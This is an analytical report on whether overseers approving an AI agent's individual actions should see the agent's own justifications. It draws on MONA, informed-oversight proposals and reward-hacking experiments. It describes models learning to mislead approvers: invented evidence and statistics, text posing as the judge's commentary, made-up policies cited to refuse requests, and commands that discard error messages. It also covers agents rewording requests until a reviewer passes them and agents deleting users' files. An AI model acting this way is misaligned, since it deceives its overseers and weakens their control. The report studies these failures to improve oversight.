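# Whether overseers should see an agent's own justifications when approving its actions

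## How step-level approval works and what the approver can be shown

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, reading the result and editing a file. Some developers use step-level approval, in which an overseer looks at one proposed action at a time and scores, permits or refuses it before anyone has seen what it leads to. The overseer, called the approver, may be a person or another model. Agents built on language models can also write text in support of an action they propose. This text is called a justification, and whoever designs the approval step has to decide whether the approver gets to read it.

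Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent proposes deleting a large directory and adds a note for the approver saying that the directory holds only caches the system can regenerate, the user has agreed, no service will fail, and the space gained is worth the deletion. The approver can learn very little about the directory from the deletion command alone, and a good deal more from the note, provided the note is true.

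Agents sometimes get such cleanups wrong. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports a user's complaint that Google's coding tool had wiped a whole drive partition. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a similar report from a startup founder, who lost most of the files in his home directory to an OpenAI agent during a cleanup task. OpenAI investigated several such deletions. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that the model tries to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, then deletes the real home directory by honest mistake. An agent making that mistake could have written, with no intent to mislead, that the directory held only temporary files.

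### Training by reward

Much of the worry about justifications comes from the way developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and a rater or program gives the results a numerical score, the reward. Training then makes whatever led to high rewards more likely. The agent's rule for picking an action in each situation is its policy. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward for language-model agents on long tasks as a sparse one for the outcome. Other methods score the steps separately. According to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), most of these still calculate a step's return by adding up the rewards that come after it, so an action earns credit for whatever it makes possible later.

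In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that picks, at step $i$,

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation the agent faces, $a$ is an action, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the last step. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the rest of the run might go. "$\arg\max_a$" means "the action that makes the following quantity largest".

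The sum over later rewards gives the agent a reason to plan ahead, including for rewards it should not get. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), divides it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are each necessary for the high return but not sufficient alone.

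One of their experiments contains both multi-step and single-step hacks. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is mainly the share of tests it passes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. This is a multi-step hack because the easy tests earn the agent no extra reward until it writes code that exploits them. The cruder, single-step hack is to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer.

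### MONA's objective and its remark on explanations

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It drops the sum over later rewards and puts the approver's forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^I(s,a)$ is what action $a$ earns by itself in situation $s$. The approval $r^A(s,a)$ is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization covers only the current step, so all the foresight comes from the approver.

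In the coding task, this removes the incentive to write easy tests. Trivial and thorough tests earn the same score at the first step, and the reward for later passing them no longer counts toward that step. The agent trained with MONA scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests they wrote themselves, but higher on the held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents identical feedback at each step, so the difference comes from whether later rewards count toward earlier actions.

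The method requires approval to be based on how good an action looks beforehand, never on what the action turned out to do. When the team instead based approval on running the plan forward and scoring the result, the multi-step hack returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduces one of the original paper's smaller environments to study how different ways of constructing approval affect protection against such hacks.

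An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could earn more by controlling that quantity directly. According to a theorem in the MONA paper, an ordinary agent has control incentives over the states and rewards of the current step and every later step, while a MONA agent has them only over the current state, reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a human rater think that its action will lead to good results.

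They accept this for practical reasons. A single action offers fewer ways to undermine an evaluation than a long plan does, it can usually do less harm, and designers can shrink the step until they can judge it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and they acknowledge that the agent will not learn excellent moves whose merit no approver could foresee. They also do not promise that multi-step hacks will never occur, since a series of steps that each look best to the approver might still end in one.

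Much then depends on how well the approver judges a single step. Farquhar and colleagues remark briefly that, however the designer builds the approval, the agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the approver assigns the score. They add that this does not affect the case for MONA but can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

Both halves of the remark follow from the objective. Write $d$ for the deletion in the disk-space case and $m$ for the note that comes with it (the paper does not separate the two). If the approver reads the note, the agent's choice covers both, and training pushes it towards the pair that maximizes

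$$r^{I}(s,d)+r^{A}(s,d,m)$$

The formula includes no later reward, so the protection against multi-step hacking still holds. But for the same deletion, the agent gains from any note $m$ that raises the approver's estimate, whether the note informs or misleads. Suppose the freed space earns a reward of 1, and an approver who knows nothing about the directory sets approval at −3, for a total of −2. If the note moves approval to +2, the total for the same deletion becomes 3.

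Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, are if anything more open to using the agent's explanation. They list it first among the things approval may draw on, and they mention that an agent could devise new strategies and explain to humans why they would work. Their experiments did not test this, so the suggestion rests on argument alone. In the coding task, they prompted the agent to give no reasoning and gave the scoring model only the problem and the test code extracted from the agent's output.

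### The kinds of text an agent writes

An agent writes a lot of text besides justifications. Its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what it writes while working out what to do. The trace need not be addressed to anyone, and it may contain doubts and discarded plans that the agent would leave out of a note to the approver.

A justification, by contrast, is written for a reader. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is instructed to give a one-sentence explanation, in a parameter named "justification", when it asks to run a command with wider permissions. The instruction appears in a change to Codex's open-source code, *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*.

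A forecast is a statement about what will happen if the action goes ahead. It can be part of a justification or stand alone, for instance as a 2% probability that some service will fail, and later events may show how accurate it was. A pointer to evidence might be a file path, a line in a log, or the place in the conversation where the user agreed to something. The approver can check the evidence directly and has to take almost nothing on the agent's word.

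The action itself can contain text that describes or justifies it. Scripts contain comments and file names, and a change to a code base usually comes with a message describing it. A designer who withholds the agent's note may still pass on a comment in the deletion script that calls the directory a harmless cache. In some tasks the action is entirely text. Another of MONA's experiments had the agent summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary, while a monitor read the full summary. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent came to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and used the tone to decide. The monitor almost never objected. In such a task, a designer cannot hide the agent's framing from an approver without hiding the action too.

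### Reading, timing and reward

Discussions of this subject often conflate three separate choices: whether the approver reads a text, when the approver reads it, and whether the agent's reward depends on it.

Two widely used products differ in what they show the approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver for the company's coding agent that sees the user's messages and the bare commands, but not the agent's own prose, its descriptions of the commands, or the results they returned. The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which does the same job for Codex, typically also sees the agent's visible updates and the tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. So "showing the approver the agent's text" may mean showing one kind of text and withholding another.

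An approver can read the same note before judging the action, after recording a provisional score, or only when the command alone isn't enough to decide. In the disk-space case, an approver who first reads that the directory holds only caches may go looking for caches, while one who lists the directory first can notice if the claim doesn't match what they saw.

A designer can separate approval from reward. One approver can read the note and decide whether the deletion runs, while another sees only the command and supplies the training score. A persuasive note might still get a bad deletion through, but the score would not reward the agent for persuading. Conversely, if a separate monitor scores the reasoning trace, the agent's reward depends on text that the approver never reads.

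The effect of a mistaken approval depends on whether approval happens in training or in use. In approval training, the approver's score is the agent's reward, so any phrase that reliably raises the score will tend to become more common over many runs. An approval gate permits or blocks actions while the agent is at work and need not change the agent. A mistaken approval at a gate may let the agent delete a user's directory. In training, the same mistake also reinforces the proposed action and the justification that came with it.

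Approval gates are now common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automated approver became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, when users were approving 97% of permission prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent optimized to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat the approval boundary as another obstacle.

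A gate affects the agent's behaviour within a session. When Auto-review refuses an action, it returns its reasons, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases. An agent could also use this feedback to reword a request until it passes. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, and the system stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row. A company that later trains its agent on the gate's past decisions has moved to approval training.

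### The four claims in the disk-space note

The agent's note makes four claims in one breath, and an approver would need something different to test each of them.

The approver, or a program acting for the approver, can check whether the directory holds only regenerable caches by listing the files and seeing whether a build script recreates them. This may take time, but it can happen before the deletion and without trusting the agent.

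A claim that the user has given permission is also a factual claim, which the approver can check against the user's own messages. The difficulty is usually deciding what the permission covers. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches of a code repository, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated approver recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered that particular action.

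The claim that no service will fail is a forecast. The approver can check which running programs have files open in the directory, which gives some evidence about whether a service will fail. Only the deletion would settle it, and MONA's condition forbids waiting for that result before scoring the action. The approver's score, $r^A$, is itself an estimate of how things will go, so an approver who copies the agent's forecast lets the agent set part of its own score.

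The note's claim that the space is worth it is a value judgement. It depends on how much the freed disk space matters compared with a slow rebuild of the caches and a small chance of an outage, which is for the user or the server's owner to decide. An approver could accept everything else in the note and still refuse, perhaps because another disk is cheap and an outage that week would be expensive.

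## The argument for showing the approver the agent's reasons

The argument for letting the approver read the agent's note rests on four premises:

- The approver has to judge an action by what it will probably lead to.
- The agent knows things about those consequences that the approver doesn't.
- Text can carry that knowledge from the agent to the approver.
- The approver can make use of the text.

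If all of these hold, an approver with the note should make fewer bad approvals, where it accepts a bad action, and fewer false rejections, where it refuses a good one.

In the disk-space case, the approver must predict what the deletion will break, because waiting to see means allowing it. Other consequences appear too late to be used in any training run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of an agent that helps with basic science that may one day improve cancer treatment. An approver can score that help only by predicting its effects.

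The agent can know more than the approver for several reasons. It may have listed the directory and read the build script. It may have worked out from several files that one service rebuilds its cache at startup. Training on a lot of code may also have given it a sense that directories with names like this one hold caches, though it couldn't explain why. An approver who gets the same listing and script has the agent's observations, but not its reasoning or what it absorbed in training.

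Some of the agent's reasons are easier to put in writing than others. A note can fully convey file names, lines of a build script, or a short chain of reasoning. But the agent may only be able to express a hunch from training as "directories like this are almost always caches", which gives the approver the conclusion without the grounds. Some notes are also easier for the approver to use. Anyone with access to the server can follow up a file path, but an approver with a few seconds per request may be unable to assess a claim about how five services interact.

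### What an uninformed approver costs

Suppose agents on many servers propose 100 deletions like this one. In 80 cases the directory holds only caches, and clearing it is worth 1 unit to the owner. In the other 20 the deletion destroys something, and the owner loses 10 units. An approver who sees only the commands cannot tell the cases apart. Approving everything yields 80 − 200 = −120, so it is better to refuse everything, which yields 0. With a true and complete note for each request, the approver could allow the 80 and refuse the 20, which yields 80. Experiments are needed to show how close real approvers come to that.

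In approval training, the harm goes beyond the refused cleanups, because an agent whose deletions always score badly stops proposing even the good ones. Unless the approver separately rewards looking inside a directory before deleting it, the agent also has little reason to learn to do so, since the deletion gets the same score either way.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how well the approver could foresee the results of actions in Camera Dropbox, a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the game. It can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, scoring twice. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that plays as intended, then added random error. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized only one step at a time played as intended. The larger the error, the more steps ahead the agent had to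 optimize to complete the task at all, and agents that optimize further ahead are the ones that learn to block the camera. Even with large errors, the team could find a setting where the agent completed the task without blocking the camera, so the approver's forecasts need not be excellent. But when the approver is badly informed, the designer has to let the agent optimize further ahead, which MONA is meant to avoid.

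For very capable agents, the same paper illustrates the drawback with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An approver judging it at the time would probably have scored it low, and under MONA the eventual win could not have made up for that. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

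Giving up strategies that overseers don't understand would only be a loss in Go, because the rules specify winning perfectly. In other tasks the reward may be wrong, and a strategy nobody understands might be a discovery or might be exploiting the mistake. People cannot always tell which, so Farquhar and colleagues accept losing some discoveries for the sake of safety. Explanations could reduce that loss by letting experts approve moves they would not foresee but could follow once told the reasons. AlphaGo's Move 37 may have been one of these. Players did come to understand it, but by then they had seen the rest of the game.

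### Informed oversight

An approver that is more capable than an agent does not necessarily know what the agent knows. Christiano named this the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes it for a strong overseer B and a weaker agent A. The agent produces an output $y$ and receives the reward $B(y)$, while $U(y)$ measures how good the output is by B's standards. If $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, meaning roughly that A knows nothing that would let it predict errors in the score, then maximizing the reward is equivalent to maximizing $U$ from A's point of view. This condition can fail even when B is more capable, because A may have thoughts while producing $y$ that B never has.

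Arbital's example is a Sudoku with many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands over only part of its solution. The overseer can also solve Sudokus, but most of its solutions don't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution. If the agent justifies its answer by showing the completed grid, the overseer can check it in a minute without trusting the agent.

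Suppose the overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect them. It must score all cat pictures alike, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a message out. According to a comment on the Arbital entry, a justification can't help here as it did with the Sudoku. A short proof can show that a picture contains a message, but not that it contains none. The overseer needs the case against the picture, which an agent seeking approval has no reason to supply. The claim in the disk-space deletion note that "no service will fail" raises the same problem, because it is also a claim that something is absent.

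In Christiano's example, an overseer may be unable to judge whether a painting is original without knowing which works the agent drew on. A log of what the agent looked up while painting would help, but the log would be empty if the agent had memorized the works in training, because the knowledge would then be in the numerical weights of its network. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, describes a version in which the agent writes a critical analysis using a library so large that the overseer can check only a small fraction of the books. An agent that copied could attach an essay on its influences that mentions every book except the one it copied.

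Sometimes the agent gives its reasons in full and the approver still can't use them. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can either approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse because they don't understand the argument and risk "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do. He also describes developers as unable to go slowly because others won't, so refusing would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Step-level approval makes the choice harder because the approver has to score the design before seeing any results.

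### Approving only what the approver understands

A cautious designer might settle for an approver that gives a low score to any action whose rationale it can't follow, and let the agent attach an explanation as a hint. This limits the agent to actions its approver can appreciate, but the approver can improve. In iterated amplification, Christiano's training scheme, the human overseer is assisted by several copies of the current AI, in the hope of remaining more capable than the AI being trained.

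Christiano objects to this rule because some actions reliably turn out well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an approver who insists on understanding the reasons can never reward those actions. Amplification may eventually let the approver understand the reasons, but by then the agent may be capable of further actions whose reasons are even harder to understand. He also doubts that hints convey enough. An agent can know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, and an approver sometimes needs help seeing why an action is bad.

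The approver could relax the rule and accept "this has worked before" as an explanation. Christiano thinks reasoning from past success is too useful to give up, but accepting it brings back the original problem. For example, if an agent defending a network uses a measure that happens to stop the detector from reporting attacks, that measure will have an excellent record because the attacks go unreported.

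His objection to the word "understood" seems to me the more basic one to answer, because it applies to every action.

Any action has many consequences, and nobody understands them all. Deleting build caches, for example, will slow the next build and might break a script that a colleague writes next month. An approver that refuses every action it doesn't fully understand must refuse everything, but if it understands only some of the consequences, it may miss a harmful one.

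Christiano's account of informed oversight offers a more usable standard: the approver should be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good the action is. An approver can meet this standard without knowing about the colleague's future script, since the agent doesn't know about it either, but fails it by missing a folder of customer invoices that the agent noticed in the directory. The standard becomes more demanding as the agent learns more.

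Under another possible rule, the approver asks how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. Christiano replies that people who devise a sophisticated action usually know why it works, while an approver looking at someone else's proposal may not. An explanation could give the approver that knowledge. But if the approver asks only for an explanation it can follow, an agent that searched for harmful plans with ordinary-sounding explanations would also satisfy it.

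### Saunders's proposals

An explanation doesn't have to be prose. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders designs an experiment in which an agent censors data. The agent rewrites each record so that it stays close to the original but no one can use it to predict a sensitive fact. The overseer sees the rewritten records, learns the sensitive fact for half of them and tries to predict it for the rest. The agent gets a higher reward when the overseer fails. Saunders also gives the agent a conflicting goal, to secretly encode the fact in the records, and its own network that learns to recover it. He expects the agent to find a code that its network can read and the overseer can't.

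The agent then hands over its network as the explanation. The overseer runs it on the records to find out how much they still reveal, without having to follow an argument. The agent can choose how honest to be by setting the amount of random noise in the copy it hands over. Saunders describes this design but reports no results. Farquhar and colleagues used a related check in their loan task. They changed only the nationality on each application and ran the agent again. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that it relied on nationality, something the monitor reading its summaries had missed.

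For the disk-space request, the equivalent would be a program that predicts which services fail when a given directory is deleted. The approver could test it on earlier deletions with known results, then run it on this one. This would let the approver use hunches the agent can't put into words. The approver would still have to judge whether the space is worth the risk of an outage. The approach assumes that the agent's knowledge is in a separate part that predicts one well-defined thing, and a general language model has no such part. The noise setting also lets the agent supply a useless copy.

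Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* starts from Christiano's idea of rewarding the agent for the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. When a good explanation would lower the evaluation, however, the agent does better to withhold it or to choose actions for how well they can be explained. Saunders proposes that the overseer evaluate the action before reading the new explanation, but in light of all earlier ones, and reward only information it didn't already have. If an action looks good but is actually bad, the agent then does best to propose it and explain why it is bad, which earns both rewards. The next time, the overseer has already read that explanation and scores the action poorly.

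In the disk-space case, the agent might delete what looks like a cache and then explain that it held the only copy of users' uploads. That deletion would be tolerable on a practice server but disastrous at an approval gate. Saunders himself notes that rewarding each kind of explanation only once makes training harder, and that an agent may be able to carry out a deception long before it can explain it. The method also fails for deceptions that nobody can explain in a way that carries over to new cases.

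His plagiarism proposal does without explanations. The overseer checks a random sample of the library and, if it finds copying, imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. Suppose the library has 10,000 books, the overseer checks 10, and an undetected essay earns at most 1. The chance that the sample includes the copied book is $p = 0.001$. With a penalty of $1/p = 1000$, an agent that knowingly copies can expect at most

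$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p\cdot\frac{1}{p} = 0.999 - 1 = -0.001$$

so an honest essay with any positive score is better. This requires an agent that takes the rare penalty properly into account and an overseer that can estimate $p$. Saunders also points out a side effect on agents that are unsure whether they are copying. Fearing an accidental resemblance to one of the many books on Shakespeare, such an agent might write about an obscure blog post instead.

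The completed Sudoku grid, the predictive network and the sampled books all give the overseer information without the agent making a case. The server's files and the user's messages could do the same in the disk-space case. The four premises support giving the approver what the agent knows, but not letting the agent also select the facts and argue for its own action. The agent's reasoning and hunches are harder to pass on in these ways, so the approver may still depend on what the agent writes about them.

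## The argument that approval turns reasons into persuasion

If the approver reads a justification $e$ alongside action $a$, the agent gains from any text that raises the score, as with the disk-space note. Under MONA's objective, it chooses the action and the text together:

$$(a^*,e^*)=\arg\max_{a,\,e}\big(r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a,e)\big)$$

For any one action the agent can try many texts, so each action competes with the most flattering text the agent can find for it. Let $V(s,a)$ be the action's true worth by the approver's own standards, and leave out $r^I$ to keep things simple. The best score an action can get is

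$$\max_e r^{A}(s,a,e)=V(s,a)+\max_e\big(r^{A}(s,a,e)-V(s,a)\big)$$

The last term is the largest amount by which any text could lead the approver to overrate the action. An agent can choose an action because it is good or because it is easy to oversell, so the justification affects what the agent does as well as what it writes.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent must either keep or delete a directory that contains both old caches and customers' uploads. The true value of keeping it is 6 and the true value of deleting it is 2 (both numbers are invented).

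| Action | True worth | Score on the action alone | Score with the best available text | Score without the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Delete | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

An approver who sees only the commands isn't sure what the directory holds, but still ranks the two actions correctly. The best text for keeping the directory truthfully mentions the uploads and raises that action's score to 6. The best text for deletion claims that the directory holds only caches and that the user has agreed to lose them. This raises deletion's score to 7, so training now favours deletion, with a real loss of 4.

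Without the false claims, the only argument left for deletion might be that the disk is nearly full, and deletion's score drops to 3. Keeping now leads by 3 points, compared with 1 point when the approver saw no text. True reasons therefore help this approver, and the damage comes from false ones it cannot recognize. Even with only true reasons, the approver scores deletion one point above its real worth, because the agent still chooses which facts to mention.

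### Selection without intent

The agent doesn't need to want to deceive anyone for this to happen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why training on human preferences can make models agree more with users' false beliefs. Their mathematics applies to any feature of a text. In a common formulation, training maximizes reward while keeping the model close to its starting point $\pi_0$. For an agent that chooses an action and a text, the ideal solution is

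$$\pi_\beta(a,e\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a,e\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,r(s,a,e)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes towards reward. The solution reweights the starting model's outputs by their scores, and no term in it represents what the agent believes or intends. A model might first write "the user has agreed" only because similar notes in its training data often contained it, and the phrase would still become more common if it raised scores.

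Suppose that, before training, the agent keeps the directory with an accurate note 90% of the time, deletes it with an accurate note 9% of the time, and deletes it with the false note 1% of the time. With the scores from the table (6, 3 and 7), the agent deletes the directory with the false note in about 3% of cases at $\beta=1$, 62% at $\beta=5$ and more than 99% at $\beta=10$.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature is positively correlated with $\exp(\beta r)$ among the starting model's outputs, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of training. When training is weak, misleading notes spread if they score higher on average than the others. In their experiments, the corresponding gap in favour of agreeing with the user was common, and it led to a change in behaviour in every configuration they tried. When training is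 strong, a few outputs with extremely high scores can dominate. Misleading text can then spread even though honest text scores better on average, so an approver who is usually right may still be unsafe to train against.

### What short-sighted optimization leaves open

MONA leaves the agent a reason to sway the current approval, as Farquhar and colleagues' theorem on control incentives (Theorem 3.1) implies. They prove it using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph marks the agent's decision and the quantities that training maximizes. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through $X$, to one of the maximized quantities.

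For an ordinary agent, a path runs from the current action $a_i$ through every later state to every later reward:

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over all of them. Training a MONA agent at step $i$ maximizes only the instantaneous reward and the approval for that step, so the only paths that count lead from the action, through the current state, to one of these two. Later rewards still occur, but no path through them leads to anything that training at step $i$ maximizes.

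The diagram has no separate node for a justification. If we add one, an arrow runs from the justification to the approver's belief about the action, and another runs from that belief to the approval. By the same criterion, the agent then has a control incentive over the approver's belief, and it can act on that incentive without touching the directory.

MONA does prevent longer schemes, such as writing honest notes for a week so that the approver will trust a false one later, because the agent gains nothing from them. But for the same reason, the agent loses nothing if a false note makes the approver distrust it the next day.

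The theorem shows only that the agent could gain by controlling the approval. Experiments are needed to determine whether training teaches agents to do so, and how quickly.

### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model usually learns to predict human ratings, and the language model then trains to maximize the predicted rating. In one of the study's two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program and gave no argument for it.

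The team recruited 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate the programs. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes for each answer. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct judgments.

The question-answering task used two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general chat preferences. The table gives the evaluators' error rates before and after training. "Bad approvals" is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

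| Task and reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Bad approvals, before | Bad approvals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. Before, the made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

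In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The code had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. With full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose.

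Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward and used no human evaluators. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the evaluators' information because real evaluators often lack information too.

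The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor guide to approvers with normal access to the evidence. They are more relevant to an approver that reads a note about a directory it cannot open. Such an approver, like a reward model that reads an argument about a passage it has never seen, can reward little except plausibility. The corrected experiment suggests that the problem is much smaller when the agent can find the right answer and the approver can recognize it.

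### Experiments with model approvers

However, full information is not always enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and the worked solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The agent's reward was the share of eight such verdicts that called its answer correct. In this report's terms, the answer is the action and most of the solution is its justification. The judge had all the information it needed to solve each problem, and it solved about two-thirds of such problems when it tried them itself.

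During training, accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge accepted more and more incorrect solutions, and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell too. Growing leniency can also lower this correlation, so the fall alone doesn't show that the judge had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The solutions began to include commentary written as if by the judge, or by a critic who was not taking part. About 90% of solutions included it by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The agent also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Telling the agent to set out its solution in numbered steps did not help, as accuracy peaked lower and then dropped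 quickly. Kenton and colleagues ran this setup as a baseline for a method that adds a trained critic, which kept the judge reliable for much longer.

Persuasive text can also work on approvers that played no part in the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge that reasons before it scores. The model learned to refuse a request by citing a usage policy it had invented to fit that request, then add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave these outputs high scores, as did GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against similar tricks to the judge's instructions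 after seeing them in preliminary runs.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that hiding the justification would not stop the persuasion, because an action can mislead by itself. Wen and colleagues' programs came with no explanation, yet bad approvals rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its incorrect programs could still pass every test the evaluators thought to run. (Chandna and colleagues point out that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.)

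*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler case, in which an assistant installs software and a human evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can add a few characters to its command to discard any error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a reasonably good sign, the assistant learns in training to hide its failures. The analysis excludes anything the assistant might tell the human about the results, so all the deception in the example comes from the action.

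An agent can also mislead through its actions, so withholding its justifications only limits its ability to mislead the approver. But showing them increases that ability a good deal, because the agent can write any number of justifications for the same deletion with almost no effort, whereas to mislead through the action it has to change the action. If a command discards errors, for example, an approver who reads the command and not just the log can at least see the part that does so.

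Another objection is that the most persuasive text may be true. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence for this. They instructed the agent to give wrong final answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the agent came to solve problems about as well as an agent without the instruction. They suggest that being right was the easier way to win. With a weakened judge, though, the agent learned to answer correctly and then went on to hack the reward.

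True statements can mislead too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, the model received the top rating from evaluators on more than 80% of its responses. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including paltering, which means creating a false impression with literally true statements.

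An agent may also do too much to inform its approver. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent corrects an evaluator's low opinion of its work, but gives up something more valuable to do so. They compare it to a PhD student who uses a whole weekly meeting to report on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that when an evaluator sees only part of what happens, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not optimal must make the evaluator overestimate it more than an optimal policy would, overjustify, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

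A third objection is that a model already trained to be honest might hardly ever write a false note, leaving further training little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues' formula supports this, since the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never produces the behaviour. A run of Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment supports it too. They accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent would have earned more by mentioning nationality in its summaries. It still didn't, probably because it was already disposed not to.

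But a low starting rate may only delay the problem. If the false note in the invented example begins at one in a million, it reaches about 2% of cases at $\beta=10$ and more than 99% at $\beta=20$. In practice, training can reinforce the note only after the agent happens to write it, so behaviour that is rare enough may never take hold. A good disposition may also be too narrow. The loan agent still avoided naming nationality but conveyed it through tone. Similarly, an agent that never states a falsehood could still learn which true facts to leave out.

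### Penalizing falsehoods that someone catches

Designers could keep the agent's justifications and penalize the agent whenever they catch it in a falsehood, but this also rewards the agent for not being caught.

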